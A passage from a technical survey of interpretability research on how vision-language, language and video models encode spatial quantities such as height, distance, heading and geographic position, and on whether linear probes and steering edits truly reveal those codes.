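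The left–right vectors had cosines near zero with both the height and distance vectors. The cosines between "above" and "far", and between "below" and "close", ranged from 0.1 to 0.65. The table shows results for NVILA and RoboRefer on EmbSpatial-Bench, a benchmark of indoor scenes. The accuracy figures are for questions about distance, where guessing would score 25%. In a counter-example, the farther object is lower in the image.

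| Model | Distance coherence | Entanglement index | Accuracy when farther is higher | Accuracy on counter-examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVILA, original | 0.052 | 0.539 | 49.0% | 27.1% |
| NVILA + 80,000 | 0.070 | 0.606 | 57.7% | 15.5% |
| NVILA + 400,000 | 0.095 | 0.589 | 61.1% | 34.1% |
| NVILA + 800,000 | 0.089 | 0.591 | 63.2% | 38.8% |
| NVILA + 2 million | 0.104 | 0.550 | 60.7% | 41.1% |
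| RoboRefer | 0.182 | 0.362 | 87.0% | 59.7% |

The distance axis had the lowest coherence in every model. A coherence of 0.052 means that a typical difference vector lies about 77° from the average "far" direction. Even in RoboRefer, the best of these models, the angle is about 65°, so "far" is an average over widely scattered vectors. On RoboRefer's vertical axis, where coherence is 0.830, the angle is 24°.

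RoboRefer has the lowest index and the highest accuracy in this family, but its training differed in several ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the geometry. Within the NVILA series, accuracy on counter-examples rose from 15.5% to 41.1% after the first round of extra training, while the index fell only from 0.606 to 0.550.

Results from other models weaken the connection further. The original Molmo has an index of 0.279, lower than RoboRefer's, but it answered only 34.9% of counter-examples correctly. In the upper layers of Qwen3-VL-235B, the index swings between 0.3 and 0.7 from layer to layer. Distance coherence predicts accuracy better. Min and colleagues measured it on a separate set of synthetic scenes and found rank correlations of 0.76 and 0.80 with accuracy on the counter-examples of two image benchmarks.

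### Could the evaluation images produce the angle?

The index comes only from EmbSpatial images, where the farther object is higher in 80.9% of the distance questions, lower in 10.7% and at nearly the same height in the remaining 8.4%. Height and distance are therefore correlated, as in the correlated-coordinates example, where perpendicular encoding directions produced difference-in-means directions 37° apart.

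A rough calculation shows how large the effect could be. Suppose a network has perpendicular, equally strong directions for distance and height, and its hidden state contains both differences whenever it answers a question about distance. The average "far" vector then contains one unit of distance and 0.809 − 0.107 = 0.70 units of height. If the "above" vector contains only height, the cosine between them is

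0.70 / √(1 + 0.70²) = 0.57

which is about what NVILA shows. With height at half strength, the cosine is 0.33, close to RoboRefer's index. The skew in the images could therefore account for the whole angle without any tilt in the network's distance direction.

Such a network could still take the shortcut, because its later layers might use the height signal to answer questions about distance. But an edit could then remove the height signal without changing the distance signal, which is impossible if the two share a direction. To distinguish the cases, one could give counter-examples the same total weight as the other images when averaging. The height differences would then largely cancel from the "far" vector, and any remaining overlap would be a property of the network.

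The synthetic scenes, called SpatialTunnel, remove the skew. Each shows two objects at fixed depths in a corridor that looks the same above and below the camera's line of sight. The researchers moved each object through 16 positions around the floor, walls and ceiling, so that height no longer predicted depth. They scored each model by the probability it assigned to the correct yes-or-no answer.

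| Model | Score when farther is higher | Score when farther is lower |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 0.776 | 0.360 |
| NVILA, original | 0.504 | 0.471 |
| NVILA + 2 million | 0.875 | 0.749 |
| RoboRefer | 0.816 | 0.770 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 0.948 | 0.880 |

The original NVILA is close to guessing, so its small gap doesn't indicate robustness. The large gap for Qwen2.5-VL-3B can't come from a skewed test set, so that model's answers about distance depend on height. The tunnel results therefore confirm the shortcut in the models' behaviour. But Min and colleagues report only accuracy and distance coherence for the tunnel, not the index, so the angle between the two directions remains uncertain.

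Besides height, object size can serve as a shortcut for judging distance. In a version of the tunnel with objects of varying size, Molmo with 2 million extra examples scored 0.888 when the farther object was much smaller than the nearer one and 0.643 when it was much larger. Its "far" direction might therefore overlap with its "small" direction as well as its "above" direction.

*Where Do Vision-Language Models Get Left and Right?* (2026) describes earlier work that tested 14 vision-language models with blank images as a control. In every capable model, left–right answers depended on the image, but vertical answers relied largely on prior expectations, such as that a lamp usually hangs above a table. Swapping "lamp" and "table" in a question reverses both the expectation and the true relation, so the "above" vector may partly encode where objects usually are. There are few such expectations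 about left and right, which may help explain why the left–right direction looks more independent.

### Opposite and diagonal relations in a text model

Language models can also represent spatial relations without images. In *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models*, Tehenan, Moya and colleagues (2025) gave a Llama 3.2 model sentences such as "The cup is above the table", built from 61 objects and six relations. If the model had three straight spatial axes, the vector for "below" would point opposite to the one for "above", and the vector for "diagonally above and right" would match the sum of those for "above" and "right". The table shows how far the layer 24 vectors were from this ideal in the full hidden state and after PCA reduced them to a few dimensions.

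| Ideal | Error in the full hidden state | Error after PCA |
|---|---|---|
| "Above" is opposite to "below" | 63° | 12° |
| "Left" is opposite to "right" | 15° | 5° |
| "In front" is opposite to "behind" | 84° | 6° |
| Diagonals are sums (average of four) | 67° | 6° |

PCA subtracts the vectors' average and discards the weaker directions, and either step could improve the fit. For example, suppose "above" is *m* + *a* and "below" is *m* − *a*, where *m* is a shared vector perpendicular to *a*. If *m* has 38% of the squared length of *a*, the two vectors are 63° short of opposite, and subtracting *m* makes them exactly opposite.

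Random vectors would be very unlikely to form three opposed pairs after PCA, so the model probably has some three-axis structure. But the large errors in the full hidden state mean the vectors also contain a lot that doesn't fit this structure. The fit after PCA was looser, with errors from 4° to 34°, when the researchers included all twelve diagonal relations in three dimensions.

Tehenan and colleagues then added each PCA direction to the hidden state and asked the model where the object was. The answer matched the added direction in all 100 tests each for "above", "below" and "left", in 79 for "right", in 62 for "in front" and in only 5 for "behind". "Behind" didn't look unusual in the PCA plots, but "in front" and "behind" were the least opposed pair in the full hidden state. The researchers suggest that "in front of" is harder to steer because it spans several tokens, but that doesn't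 explain the poor result for "behind".

The test checks for a relation word in the answer, so a direction that only makes the word "above" more likely would also pass. A stricter test would require an answer that follows from the relation, such as which object is at the bottom.

### When image and caption directions don't meet

In CLIP and similar models, one network turns an image into a vector and another does the same for a caption. The dot product of the two vectors is the model's score for how well the caption fits. These models are good at recognising objects but close to chance at telling left from right.

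Mostajabdaveh and Zhou looked for the cause in ten such models. They used photographs of two objects, one to the left of, to the right of, on or under the other. They subtracted the vector for each photograph's mirror image from that of the photograph to isolate what changes when left and right are exchanged. A linear probe on the difference identified the left–right relation with 77% to 99% accuracy. But when the models had to choose between a photograph and its mirror image for a caption, the caption's relation word had no detectable effect.

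The angles explain this failure. For ordinary captions, the vector from "right" to "left" had a cosine of at most 0.079, in absolute value, with the direction that best separated the images. The model's score is the dot product of an image vector and a caption vector, so when these two directions are nearly perpendicular, the difference between the images has little effect on which caption scores higher. This result does not depend on the choice of inner product, because stretching the image vectors and shrinking the caption vectors to match would leave a dot product of zero unchanged.

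The researchers could even predict accuracy from the geometry. Let Δ be the difference between the average image vectors for "left" and "right", *S* the covariance of the image vectors within each group, and *c* the difference between the two caption vectors. If both groups follow a normal distribution, the share of correct choices is

Φ( *c* · Δ / (2 √(*c*ᵀ*S* *c*)) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For left and right, this formula came within 1.6 percentage points of the observed accuracy on average. The observed accuracy was 50.2%, while the best possible direction would have reached 93.5%.

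They also compared the plane containing the image directions for left–right and on–under with the plane containing the matching differences between captions. Across the ten models, the two principal cosines were at most 0.239 and 0.077, so the principal angles between the planes were at least about 76° and 86°. The larger cosine is about three times the average for random planes in 512 dimensions, so in at least one model the overlap may be real but small.

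Mostajabdaveh and Zhou also checked whether the planes line up in an earlier layer of the caption network. They examined 147 layers in eight models, and every principal cosine fell within the range they got with shuffled labels.

A small overlap between the caption and image directions can be enough to distinguish left from right if the signal is strong. In a search of a million captions, no pair did this reliably in nine of the ten models. The exception was ConvNeXt-CLIP, which has the most readable left–right code of the ten. Its best pairs typically reached about 68% accuracy on new photographs, even though their direction had an average absolute cosine of only 0.055 with the image direction.

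### Independent factors in perpendicular subspaces

In small synthetic worlds, researchers can watch right angles develop. *Transformers learn factored representations* trained networks on five hidden processes, or factors. By the end of training, the dimensions of the factors' individual subspaces added up to 14, while the combined subspace had 12, so the factors shared few directions.

The researchers measured the overlap between each pair of subspaces, from 0 (perpendicular) to 1 (complete overlap), because the dimension count alone doesn't show that the subspaces were perpendicular. Two lines 10° apart also span two dimensions. The subspaces overlapped substantially in the untrained network. During training, the overlap fell sharply for all ten pairs, but only along the first two principal components of each factor. In the theory, each factor also has two dimensions.

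The factors begin to separate in the token vectors, before the first attention layer. Each of the 432 ordinary tokens combines five outputs, though nothing in the tokens themselves shows this. After training, the token vectors had only about 12 important directions, grouped by factor. *Transformers learn factored representations* proves that a network can store such factors in perpendicular subspaces without losing information. Subspaces at oblique angles would also preserve the information, as long as they shared no direction, so the right angles were found by experiment and don't follow from the proof.

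In a second experiment, each process depended on the outputs of the ones before it, so the factors were correlated, but the networks still learned to represent them separately. Correlation in the training data therefore doesn't by itself force a network to merge two variables, so it is less clear that vision-language models had to confuse height with distance. However, these networks were small, and the dependencies among their factors had a special form that made exact separation possible.

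For the grid walker that returns to its start, the independent factors are the diagonals *x* + *y* and *x* − *y*. If networks place independent factors at right angles, these diagonals should be perpendicular in the hidden state. The directions for *x* and *y* will also be perpendicular only if the network encodes both diagonals equally strongly, which the task's symmetry makes likely.

### When a right angle is informative

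In a large hidden state, a right angle between the directions for *x* and *y* is only weak evidence for separate coordinate axes. About 17% of random pairs of directions fall within 10° of a right angle in three dimensions, but essentially all of them do in 1,600 dimensions. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* argues that gradient descent can also make the directions for independent concepts almost perpendicular under the ordinary dot product, although the training objective doesn't require it.

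A right angle is more informative if the same measurement could easily have given a different result. This is true of the factored networks, whose subspaces overlapped before training. It is also at least partly true of the vision-language models, because the method that found a right angle between left–right and height found a much smaller angle between height and distance. The comparison of images with captions is informative because the model's own score depends on the angle.

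Departures from a right angle are usually stronger evidence than right angles, because in a hidden state with thousands of dimensions, a cosine of 0.5 between well-estimated directions is very unlikely to arise by chance. But a researcher has to repeat the measurement on scenes where the two variables are uncorrelated before attributing the cosine to the network.

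## Circular and curved codes for heading and distance

A single direction in the hidden state can encode height or distance, because these variables run from low to high. A compass bearing is circular, so 359° and 1° are almost the same heading. A straight axis cannot place these two headings close together and still keep all the others apart.

### Why a heading needs two dimensions

Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *On the Continuity of Rotation Representations in Neural Networks*, call a code for rotations continuous if a small turn always produces a small change in the code. A single angle between 0 and 2π is not continuous because it jumps from 2π to 0 at the end of a full turn, whereas the pair (cos θ, sin θ) is continuous because it moves smoothly round a circle.

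Any single number that varies continuously with heading must have the same value for some pair of opposite headings. Let *f*(θ) be the number assigned to heading θ, and let *g*(θ) = *f*(θ) − *f*(θ + 180°). A half turn reverses the sign of *g*, and *g* is continuous, so it must be zero at some heading, where *f*(θ) = *f*(θ + 180°).

A continuous code for three-dimensional orientation needs at least five numbers. When Zhou and colleagues trained networks to output three-dimensional rotations, discontinuous codes gave mean errors up to 14 times higher than continuous ones. They tested codes that engineers choose for a network's output, but hidden units are usually continuous too, so the same limit applies to hidden states.

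A circular code also complicates steering. Suppose the network stores a heading as

*h* = *r* (cos θ *u* + sin θ *v*)

where *u* and *v* are perpendicular unit vectors. A small turn moves *h* along −sin θ *u* + cos θ *v*, which is perpendicular to *h* itself and different for every heading. On a flat map, one fixed vector can mean "one cell east", but on a circle no fixed vector means "ten degrees to the left".

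Mackey and colleagues used this property to separate two kinds of code in their small network, which adds numbers on two circles and also reproduces a list of eight values stored along straight axes. When they kept only the part of each hidden state that lay along its possible directions of change, the network still reproduced the list, but its addition fell to chance. When they kept only the perpendicular part, the network could still add but failed to reproduce the list. The two codes separate this cleanly because the circles are nearly perfect, and codes on other curves would separate less cleanly.

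### The taxi model's goal compass

To reach its destination, the taxi model has to favour legal moves that lead towards it. It does this with the goal compass, its circular code for the bearing to the destination. To find the code, Beckmann and colleagues first subtracted each intersection's mean from its hidden states, to reduce the contribution of the place itself. Then they sorted the states into 16 bins by bearing, averaged each bin to get a vector μ(*b*), and combined the averages into two axes:

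*v*(cos) = Σ cos θ(*b*) μ(*b*)

*v*(sin) = Σ sin θ(*b*) μ(*b*)

Projecting a hidden state onto these axes gives the cosine and sine of the decoded bearing. The researchers fitted the axes on 6,000 rides. On 3,000 new rides, the median error at layer 16 was 18.1°, compared with 90° for random guesses.

To test whether the model uses the compass, they set the compass to a chosen bearing at every move, let the model take up to 12 legal moves, and measured the direction from start to finish. Across 16 target bearings, the median deviation was also 18.1°, and the mean was 24.5°. The street layout explains little of this deviation, since the best endpoint within 12 legal moves was typically only 1.0° off. The edit was strong, with an added vector as long as the rest of the hidden state. In a smaller trial with two bearings, cutting the vector to a quarter of that length lowered the average cosine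 between the route and the target only from 0.92 to 0.83.

They also removed the compass plane altogether. The table shows the share of rides that reached the destination within 128 moves.

| Shortest distance to destination | Unedited | Compass plane removed | Random plane removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3–6 moves | 100% | 68% | 100% |
| 7–11 moves | 100% | 54% | 100% |
| 12–17 moves | 99% | 38% | 98% |
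| 18–32 moves | 94% | 23% | 94% |

Without the compass, at least 99.5% of moves remained legal at every distance. The model could still follow the streets, but it could no longer head for distant places. The rides that still succeeded may have reached their destinations by wandering. This model learned from random walks, and even when it was intact, its successful routes on trips of 10 to 25 moves averaged 3.7 times the shortest length.

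The compass and the intersection code therefore have different functions. Beckmann and colleagues found that the compass raises the model's scores for legal moves towards the destination by 1.94 relative to legal moves away from it, compared with 0.11 for the intersection code. The two shortest-path models also have compasses that steer them, with median errors of 23° and 26°, but reliably identify fewer than a fifth of Manhattan's intersections, so a usable compass evidently doesn't require a good map.

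The compass could have more than two dimensions, and the method would still return only two axes. Any part of the bin averages that completed two cycles per full turn would cancel in both sums, so the method would miss it. The ablation shows that the plane matters a great deal, but not that it contains the whole bearing code.

### A distance that bends through six dimensions

Distance along a line doesn't wrap round, so a network could represent it on a single straight axis, but networks sometimes use a curve instead. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks in text with a fixed maximum line width. The model has to track how many characters the current line contains, although its input doesn't state the length of each token. This count gives a position on the page, which differs from the token's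 position in the input.

The researchers wrapped prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters and averaged the layer 2 hidden states for each character count from 1 to 150. The averages formed a twisting curve with an intrinsic dimension of 1 and a 95% linear dimension of 6, meaning that six principal components were needed to hold 95% of the variance. A linear probe read the character count after layer 1 with an R² of 0.985, a result that on its own might wrongly suggest a straight axis.

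A sparse dictionary, which describes hidden states as sums of a few directions, called features, from a very large set, recovers the same curve. Ten features together cover the character count. One is active from about 35 to 55 characters and another from about 45 to 65, and the ranges widen as the count rises. Only two or three features are active at a time, and combining them reproduces the curve closely. The features resemble place cells, neurons that fire when an animal is in particular locations.

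A curved code is useful partly because it can separate neighbouring counts while keeping all the codes at similar lengths. On a straight ray, 150 counts spaced δ apart would need lengths from δ to 150δ. Transformers also rescale the hidden state before each attention or feed-forward step, which would remove most of these differences in length.

Adding a second circle can move neighbouring counts further apart. If 150 counts are spaced evenly round one circle of radius 1, neighbours are 0.042 apart. If the code instead uses two circles of equal radius, with each vector still of length 1, and the counts go round the first circle once and the second five times, neighbours are 0.151 apart, more than three times as far. The second circle also adds a ripple to the similarities. Counts 15 apart have a cosine of about −0.10, but counts 30 apart have a cosine of 0.65, because they coincide on the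 second circle.

Gurnee and colleagues found ripples of this kind in Claude. The cosine between the vectors for two counts falls below zero as the gap between the counts grows, then becomes positive again. They explain the ripples as a compromise, because a code in which each count was similar only to its close neighbours and perpendicular to the rest would need far more dimensions, and the best approximation in a few dimensions has ripples. A code made only of circles like those in the calculation would explain at most 10% less variance than the same number of principal components, so circles describe the code fairly well.

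Interventions confirm that the model uses the curve. Removing the six-dimensional subspace substantially increased the prediction error only when the next token was a line break. In one test sentence, the researchers replaced the average state for the true count, 42, with the average for another count. Making this change only within the six dimensions, at three early layers and the last two tokens, was enough to change whether the model broke the line. In large tables, the model's codes for row and column numbers have similar ripples, so curved codes also appear for positions on a two-dimensional layout.

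### How attention compares two curves

Bending also makes quantities easier to compare. The model stores the width of earlier lines on a second curve, at the line-break tokens, and has to detect when the current count approaches that width. An attention head scores an earlier token by transforming its vector and the current token's vector and taking their dot product. If the count *i* and the width *k* each lay on one straight axis, the score would be proportional to *i* × *k*, so it would keep growing with *i* instead of peaking when *i* is close to *k*.

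On a circle, a head can rotate one code before comparing it. Let the count have the code (cos ω*i*, sin ω*i*), where ω sets the angle per character, and let the width have the same kind of code. If the head rotates the count forward by ε characters, the dot product is

cos(ω(*k* − *i* − ε))

This is largest when the line has exactly ε characters left, whatever its width. Gurnee and colleagues found heads that align the two curves in this way. A single head gives similar outputs for 5 and 17 remaining characters, so several heads with different offsets work together, usually about three to a set. Their combined output traces a new curve for the number of characters remaining, with 92% of its variance in two dimensions.

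Late in the network, the codes for characters remaining on the line and for the length of the next word lie in nearly perpendicular subspaces, so a flat boundary in their combined space can separate words that fit on the line from words that don't. On real text, such a boundary ranked a random line break above a random non-break 91% of the time.

Attention also creates the curve. The outputs of each important first-layer head lie almost on a straight ray, but the heads cover different stretches of the line, and the sum of their outputs is curved. In the grid walkers, a single attention step produced straight axes by averaging almost uniformly, so attention can create both straight and curved codes.

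### Steering along a curve

An edit that moves a state gradually from one value to another can follow a curved code or cut across it. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, compared the two. Straight-line steering mixes the start and end states:

*h*(*t*) = (1 − *t*) *h*₀ + *t* *h*₁, for *t* from 0 to 1

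Manifold steering fits a smooth curve *s*(*u*) through the average hidden states, where *u* is the variable itself, and mixes the values of *u* instead:

*h*(*t*) = *s*((1 − *t*) *u*₀ + *t* *u*₁)

A straight path between two headings has the same endpoints as the path along the circle, but it passes through the circle's interior. On a circle of radius 1, the midpoint of a straight path between headings 90° apart lies in the correct intermediate direction but only 0.71 from the centre, so it encodes that heading more weakly. Between opposite headings, the midpoint is the centre, which encodes no heading.

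In Llama 3.1 8B, the codes for the days of the week form a loop. Steering along the loop moved the model's answer through the days in order, while steering along a straight line made probability jump between days that aren't adjacent. Wurgaft and colleagues measured how far each path strayed from the model's ordinary outputs, and the average along the path was 0.34 for the loop and 0.93 for the straight line. Over four tasks, including months, letters and ages, the straight line was on average 2.8 times worse.

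They found the same contrast for places. A language model read a random walk over words arranged in a 5×5 grid, and its hidden states formed a dome-shaped surface. Moving along one coordinate of the surface shifted the predicted place along a row or a column, with little effect on the other coordinate. Moving in a straight line through the hidden-state space instead made the prediction jump from one end to the other.

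One world-model example is Mountain Car, a simulation in which a car has to build up speed to climb out of a valley. A recurrent network learned to predict the next video frame, and the hidden states of its image encoder trace a curve as the car's position changes. The curve folds back, so the states for the wall on one side and the goal on the other are close together. In one test, steering the hidden state along the curve produced frames in which the car climbed smoothly, whereas steering it in a straight line produced a blurred or ambiguously placed car that then jumped to its destination.

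Wurgaft and colleagues also report that distances along this curve correlate at 0.99 with distances between outputs, compared with 0.06 for straight-line distances. But these "outputs" are probabilities that they calculated from the encoder states' distances to average states. A close match was therefore partly built in, so the decoded frames are better evidence.

The difference between the paths matters only for intermediate states. The taxi teleportation edit replaces one intersection with another in a single step, so it doesn't need a path between them. The compass edit removes the old bearing and adds a new one at a length that doesn't depend on the bearing, so each target already lies on a circle.

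### Motion direction in video models

*Interpreting Physics in Video World Models* (Joseph, Garrido et al., 2026) looked for heading codes in V-JEPA 2 and VideoMAE. Both models learn from videos with parts hidden. V-JEPA 2 predicts internal representations of the missing parts, and VideoMAE reconstructs their pixels. The researchers made 392 clips of a rolling ball, with seven starting positions for each combination of eight directions and seven speeds. They trained linear probes on hidden states averaged over all the patches, the small blocks of space and time into which the network divides a clip.

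Speed was readable from the earliest layers, but direction became readable only about a third of the way through the network. At that depth in V-JEPA 2, the activity of individual feed-forward units varies with direction roughly as a cosine wave. Their preferred directions form a ring covering the full 360°, but editing only this ring did little to change the direction that a probe decoded.

To count the dimensions, the researchers trained a probe for sin θ and cos θ, removed its two readout directions from the hidden states, and trained another on what remained. They repeated this until the probes' accuracy approached chance. Accuracy fell in a sawtooth pattern, which they interpret as a sign of paired sine and cosine features. But each step removes a sine and a cosine direction together, so the pattern might have another cause.

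They put the total at 40 to 50 features around the depth where direction emerges, and up to 80 near the output. The count depends on the procedure. For layer 8 of the Large model, they list 136 dimensions in their overlap analysis but stopped their steering experiment after 25 probes, or 50 dimensions.

To test steering, the researchers edited the hidden states so that all the chosen probes would read 90°. They then measured the result with a separate probe trained on different clips. Its readings were on average 82.9° from the target before the edit, more than 50° away after an edit with one to five probes, and 11.9° away after an edit with 20 probes, which together cover 40 dimensions.

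Joseph and colleagues also compared the direction subspace with a subspace for physical plausibility. They found the second subspace by training probes to distinguish possible events from impossible ones, such as an object vanishing. The average principal angle between the two subspaces was 69° to 75° from layer 8 until near the output. They conclude that the network doesn't reuse its direction code for plausibility.

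However, random directions would give about the same angles. A random direction in 1,024 dimensions has on average 136/1,024, or 13.3%, of its squared length in a 136-dimensional subspace, and the measured overlap at layer 8 was 12.9%. In the last four layers, the direction subspace has 400 dimensions and the average angle drops to about 52°, again as expected by chance. So the comparison gives no sign of shared structure, but it doesn't rule out reuse, because it compares readout directions, which can be nearly perpendicular even when the encoding directions overlap, and because the two sets of probes came from different kinds of video.

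### Why one code yields to a two-dimensional edit

Editing two dimensions is enough to change the taxi model's compass, while changing the video model's direction code seems to require editing about forty. Much of this difference probably comes from how the researchers chose which dimensions to edit.

Repeated probing can count one variable many times. Suppose two entries of a hidden state both contain *s*, the first with very little noise and the second with more. A probe relies almost entirely on the first entry. Removing that readout direction leaves the second entry, and a new probe can still recover *s* from it, so the count is at least two. But *s* moves both entries equally, so its encoding direction is (1, 1). Removing that direction leaves only the difference between the entries, which is noise.

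*LEACE* proves that no linear classifier can beat a constant guess if every class has the same average hidden state. The averages for eight directions of motion differ along at most seven dimensions, so if those were removed, no linear probe for direction could beat a constant guess on the same clips. Removing two dimensions is enough to prevent linear regression from recovering sin θ and cos θ. With equally filled bins, the taxi researchers' formula produces these two axes, so their method would also remove this information from the video model's states.

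A similar argument applies to steering. If μ(θ) is the average hidden state for direction θ, adding the single difference-in-means vector μ(90°) − μ(θ) shifts every linear probe's output by exactly the difference between its average outputs for the two directions. Joseph and colleagues instead used readout directions, and an edit along a few of these leaves other copies of the signal in place. In the taxi model, edits along probe weights also moved the taxi less reliably than difference-in-means edits.

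The dozens of dimensions in the video model still show that a probe can recover direction from many separate parts of the hidden state. Some of this redundancy may come from pooling over patches. Early in the network, direction signals depend on where the ball is in the frame. Later, a probe can decode direction from single patches, and probes trained on one half of the frame begin to work on the other. If patches in different places still use somewhat different planes for direction, their average contains several planes at once. In the taxi model, the compass edit instead acts on the hidden state of a single token, from which the model predicts the next move.

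Position may contribute further copies of the direction signal. In the test clips of *V-JEPA-LM* (2026), the object's position at the first time step revealed its direction of motion, and SigLIP, which encodes still images, scored 97.4% on direction, close to V-JEPA's 98.8%. The rolling-ball clips avoid this shortcut by varying the starting position within each direction. But the fastest ball starts somewhere in a 4-metre square and travels about 4.7 metres, so its final position reveals much of its direction. Some of the dimensions that predict direction could therefore encode where the ball ended up.

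The two experiments also measured success differently. The taxi edit changed the model's route, while the video edit changed what another probe read at the same layer. It is therefore still unknown how many dimensions V-JEPA 2's own later layers use to read direction. To find out, researchers could apply the difference-in-means edit to every patch, run the rest of the network, and check whether its predictions for later frames match a ball moving in the new direction.

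## Whether a measured geometry belongs to the model or to the probe

Repeated probing found dozens of dimensions in the video model's direction code, and the procedure itself may have produced many of them. The same doubt applies to any position code, because researchers choose the labels they fit probes to and the directions they edit. When they conclude that a network contains a map, they usually reason in these steps:

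1. A linear probe can read position from the hidden states.
2. The same kind of probe does worse on an untrained network or on the raw input.
3. The probe also works for places left out when fitting it.
4. Editing the hidden state along the decoded directions changes the output as predicted.
5. The network therefore represents position in this subspace and uses it.

### Position is decodable

The best-known example is the maps that Gurnee and Tegmark read from Llama-2 in 2023. For 39,585 places around the world, their linear probe on the largest model had an R² of 0.91, and a probe with a hidden layer raised this only to 0.93. But if the model stores only which country each place is in, the probe might supply the layout itself.

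A probe on the largest model has 8,192 weights per coordinate, enough to memorise a good deal, so in one test they fitted probes to only the largest principal components. This reduced the number of weights by a factor of 100 to 1,000. The probes needed far fewer components to rank places accurately by latitude and longitude than to predict the coordinates themselves. They took this gap as a sign that the model has a map in its own coordinates, and that the probe needs the extra weights to convert them to latitude and longitude. But a model that stored each place's country instead of a map could produce the same gap, because strong country directions would also be among the largest components, and sorting places roughly by country is enough to rank most of them.

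Linear probes can succeed even on untrained features. A linear probe computes a weighted sum, and a weighted sum of enough different random functions can approximate almost any smooth quantity. In *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) simulated a small network that received two coordinates encoded only as 256 random cosine waves. Even when the network's weights were random, a probe could read both coordinates almost perfectly from about 100 features. The reverse fit, which predicts the features from the coordinates, did distinguish trained from untrained networks. At a width of 1,024, the coordinates explained about 20% of the variance in the random features, compared with 78% in trained features, or 99% if training also penalised large weights.

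Kutluozen and colleagues recommend reporting the reverse score together with its upper limit. A set of *r* independent variables can explain at most the share of variance in the *r* largest principal components. For a code with eigenvalues 4, 4, 1 and 1, two coordinates can therefore explain at most 80% of the variance. The researchers showed drawings of people and animals to DINOv3, an image network trained without labels. The figures' twelve position coordinates explained 21% of the variance in its output vector, about a third of the 61% limit. For an untrained copy, the fraction was a twentieth. The limit matters because untrained networks can have very few active dimensions, which makes a high reverse score easier to reach. On two other image sets, the untrained network had the lower probe score but the higher reverse score.

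A low reverse score may also just mean that the position code is curved. According to *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026), language models represent geographic maps as curved sheets.

### Untrained networks and raw inputs do worse

Random features don't necessarily match trained ones at realistic sizes. On the drawings, R² for position averaged 0.88 with DINOv3 and 0.33 with the untrained copy, both with 768 dimensions. But these probes used a fixed penalty on large weights, which disadvantaged the untrained network. When the researchers tuned the penalty, the untrained score rose to 0.66.

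Position can also be decodable because the input contains information about it. For example, as a virtual camera moves around a simulated room, linear regression on the hidden layers of a network trained only to recognise objects can recover the camera's location, heading and distance to the nearest wall. This works even with random weights, because nearby viewpoints produce similar images and the network preserves some of that similarity. Some units resemble the brain's place cells, but removing the most place-like ones hardly affects decoding. So neither decodable position nor place-like units show that a network has learned to navigate.

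*What Do World Models Learn in RL?* (Zhang, 2026) compared probes on the networks with probes on raw input for two models that learn to simulate Atari games. IRIS compresses each frame into 16 tokens and uses a transformer to predict the next ones. DIAMOND generates frames by gradually removing noise. The table shows the R² for each variable at its best layer in Breakout, a game in which a paddle bounces a ball against bricks. The nonlinear probes have two hidden layers.

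| Variable | Raw pixels, linear | IRIS, linear | IRIS, nonlinear | DIAMOND, linear | DIAMOND, nonlinear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball, horizontal | −1.31 | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.91 |
| Ball, vertical | −0.48 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.63 |
| Paddle | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.999 | 1.000 | 0.999 |

The paddle's position is as easy to read from the pixels as from either model, so its high score isn't evidence of what the models learned. For the ball, the models do far better than the pixels. But the pixel probe scored below zero, which is worse than always guessing the average, and a probe with a strong enough penalty would simply predict the average. The pixel probe was therefore probably overfitting. The probe on an untrained model, which scored about −1.2 on every variable, probably was too. With a tuned penalty, the gap between the models and the pixels might be smaller.

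In IRIS, the ball's horizontal position can be read with an R² of 0.83 from the part that compresses single frames, and with an R² of 0.85 from the transformer. It is therefore almost as readable before the model predicts anything.

Zhang describes the codes as approximately linear, but in IRIS, the nonlinear probe removed 40% of the linear probe's remaining error for the ball's horizontal position. In one of DIAMOND's later layers, the linear probe's R² for that variable was −0.27 and the nonlinear probe's was 0.91, so linearity should be claimed only for specific layers.

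For language models, the equivalent of raw pixels is data on which words appear near each other. Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, repeated the Llama-2 analysis with static word vectors, which summarise the words that tend to appear near each word in a large body of text. He averaged the vectors of the words in each place name. In a second version, he used vectors trained on Wikipedia, one per article, so the vector for a place contains only associations with that place. The last two columns of the table show how well a probe orders places within a country and how far a typical prediction is from the true location.

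| Representation | R², latitude / longitude | Within-country correlation, latitude / longitude | Median error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged word vectors (GloVe) | 0.48 / 0.55 | 0.07 / 0.05 | 3,480 km |
| One vector per Wikipedia article | 0.79 / 0.79 | 0.25 / 0.11 | 2,448 km |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.77 / 0.81 | 0.21 / 0.13 | 1,192 km |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 / 0.90 | 0.36 / 0.24 | 758 km |

The Wikipedia vectors match the smaller language model, Pythia, on R², but their typical error is twice as large. R² squares the errors, so it depends heavily on a few places whose predicted locations are on the wrong continent.

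The language-model probes mostly recover which country a place is in. Giving every place the average coordinates of its country yields an R² of about 0.96, higher than the probe achieves on Llama-2-7B. When Barenholtz replaced each of the Llama probe's predictions with its average prediction for that country, the R² for latitude rose from 0.88 to 0.93. The differences that the probe predicted within countries therefore made its predictions less accurate overall.

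Llama-2 does encode some local geography, however. Barenholtz removed everything in the hidden states that country membership could linearly predict. A new probe could no longer recover overall coordinates, but it ordered places within countries better than the original probe had, with correlations of 0.55 for latitude and 0.53 for longitude, presumably because the original had used most of its weights to tell countries apart. When he also removed what GloVe vectors could predict, the correlations fell to 0.46 and 0.39. Some of the within-country ordering therefore comes from neither country membership nor the simple word associations that GloVe captures, though richer word associations might explain it.

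### Decoding extends to unseen places

If the hidden states had straight axes for latitude and longitude across the whole world, a probe fitted on four continents would place the fifth correctly. Barenholtz held out each continent in turn, and every representation he tried failed this test, including Llama-2's. Llama-2's R² was −0.22 for latitude and −0.64 for longitude, and the typical longitude error for places in the Americas was 152°.

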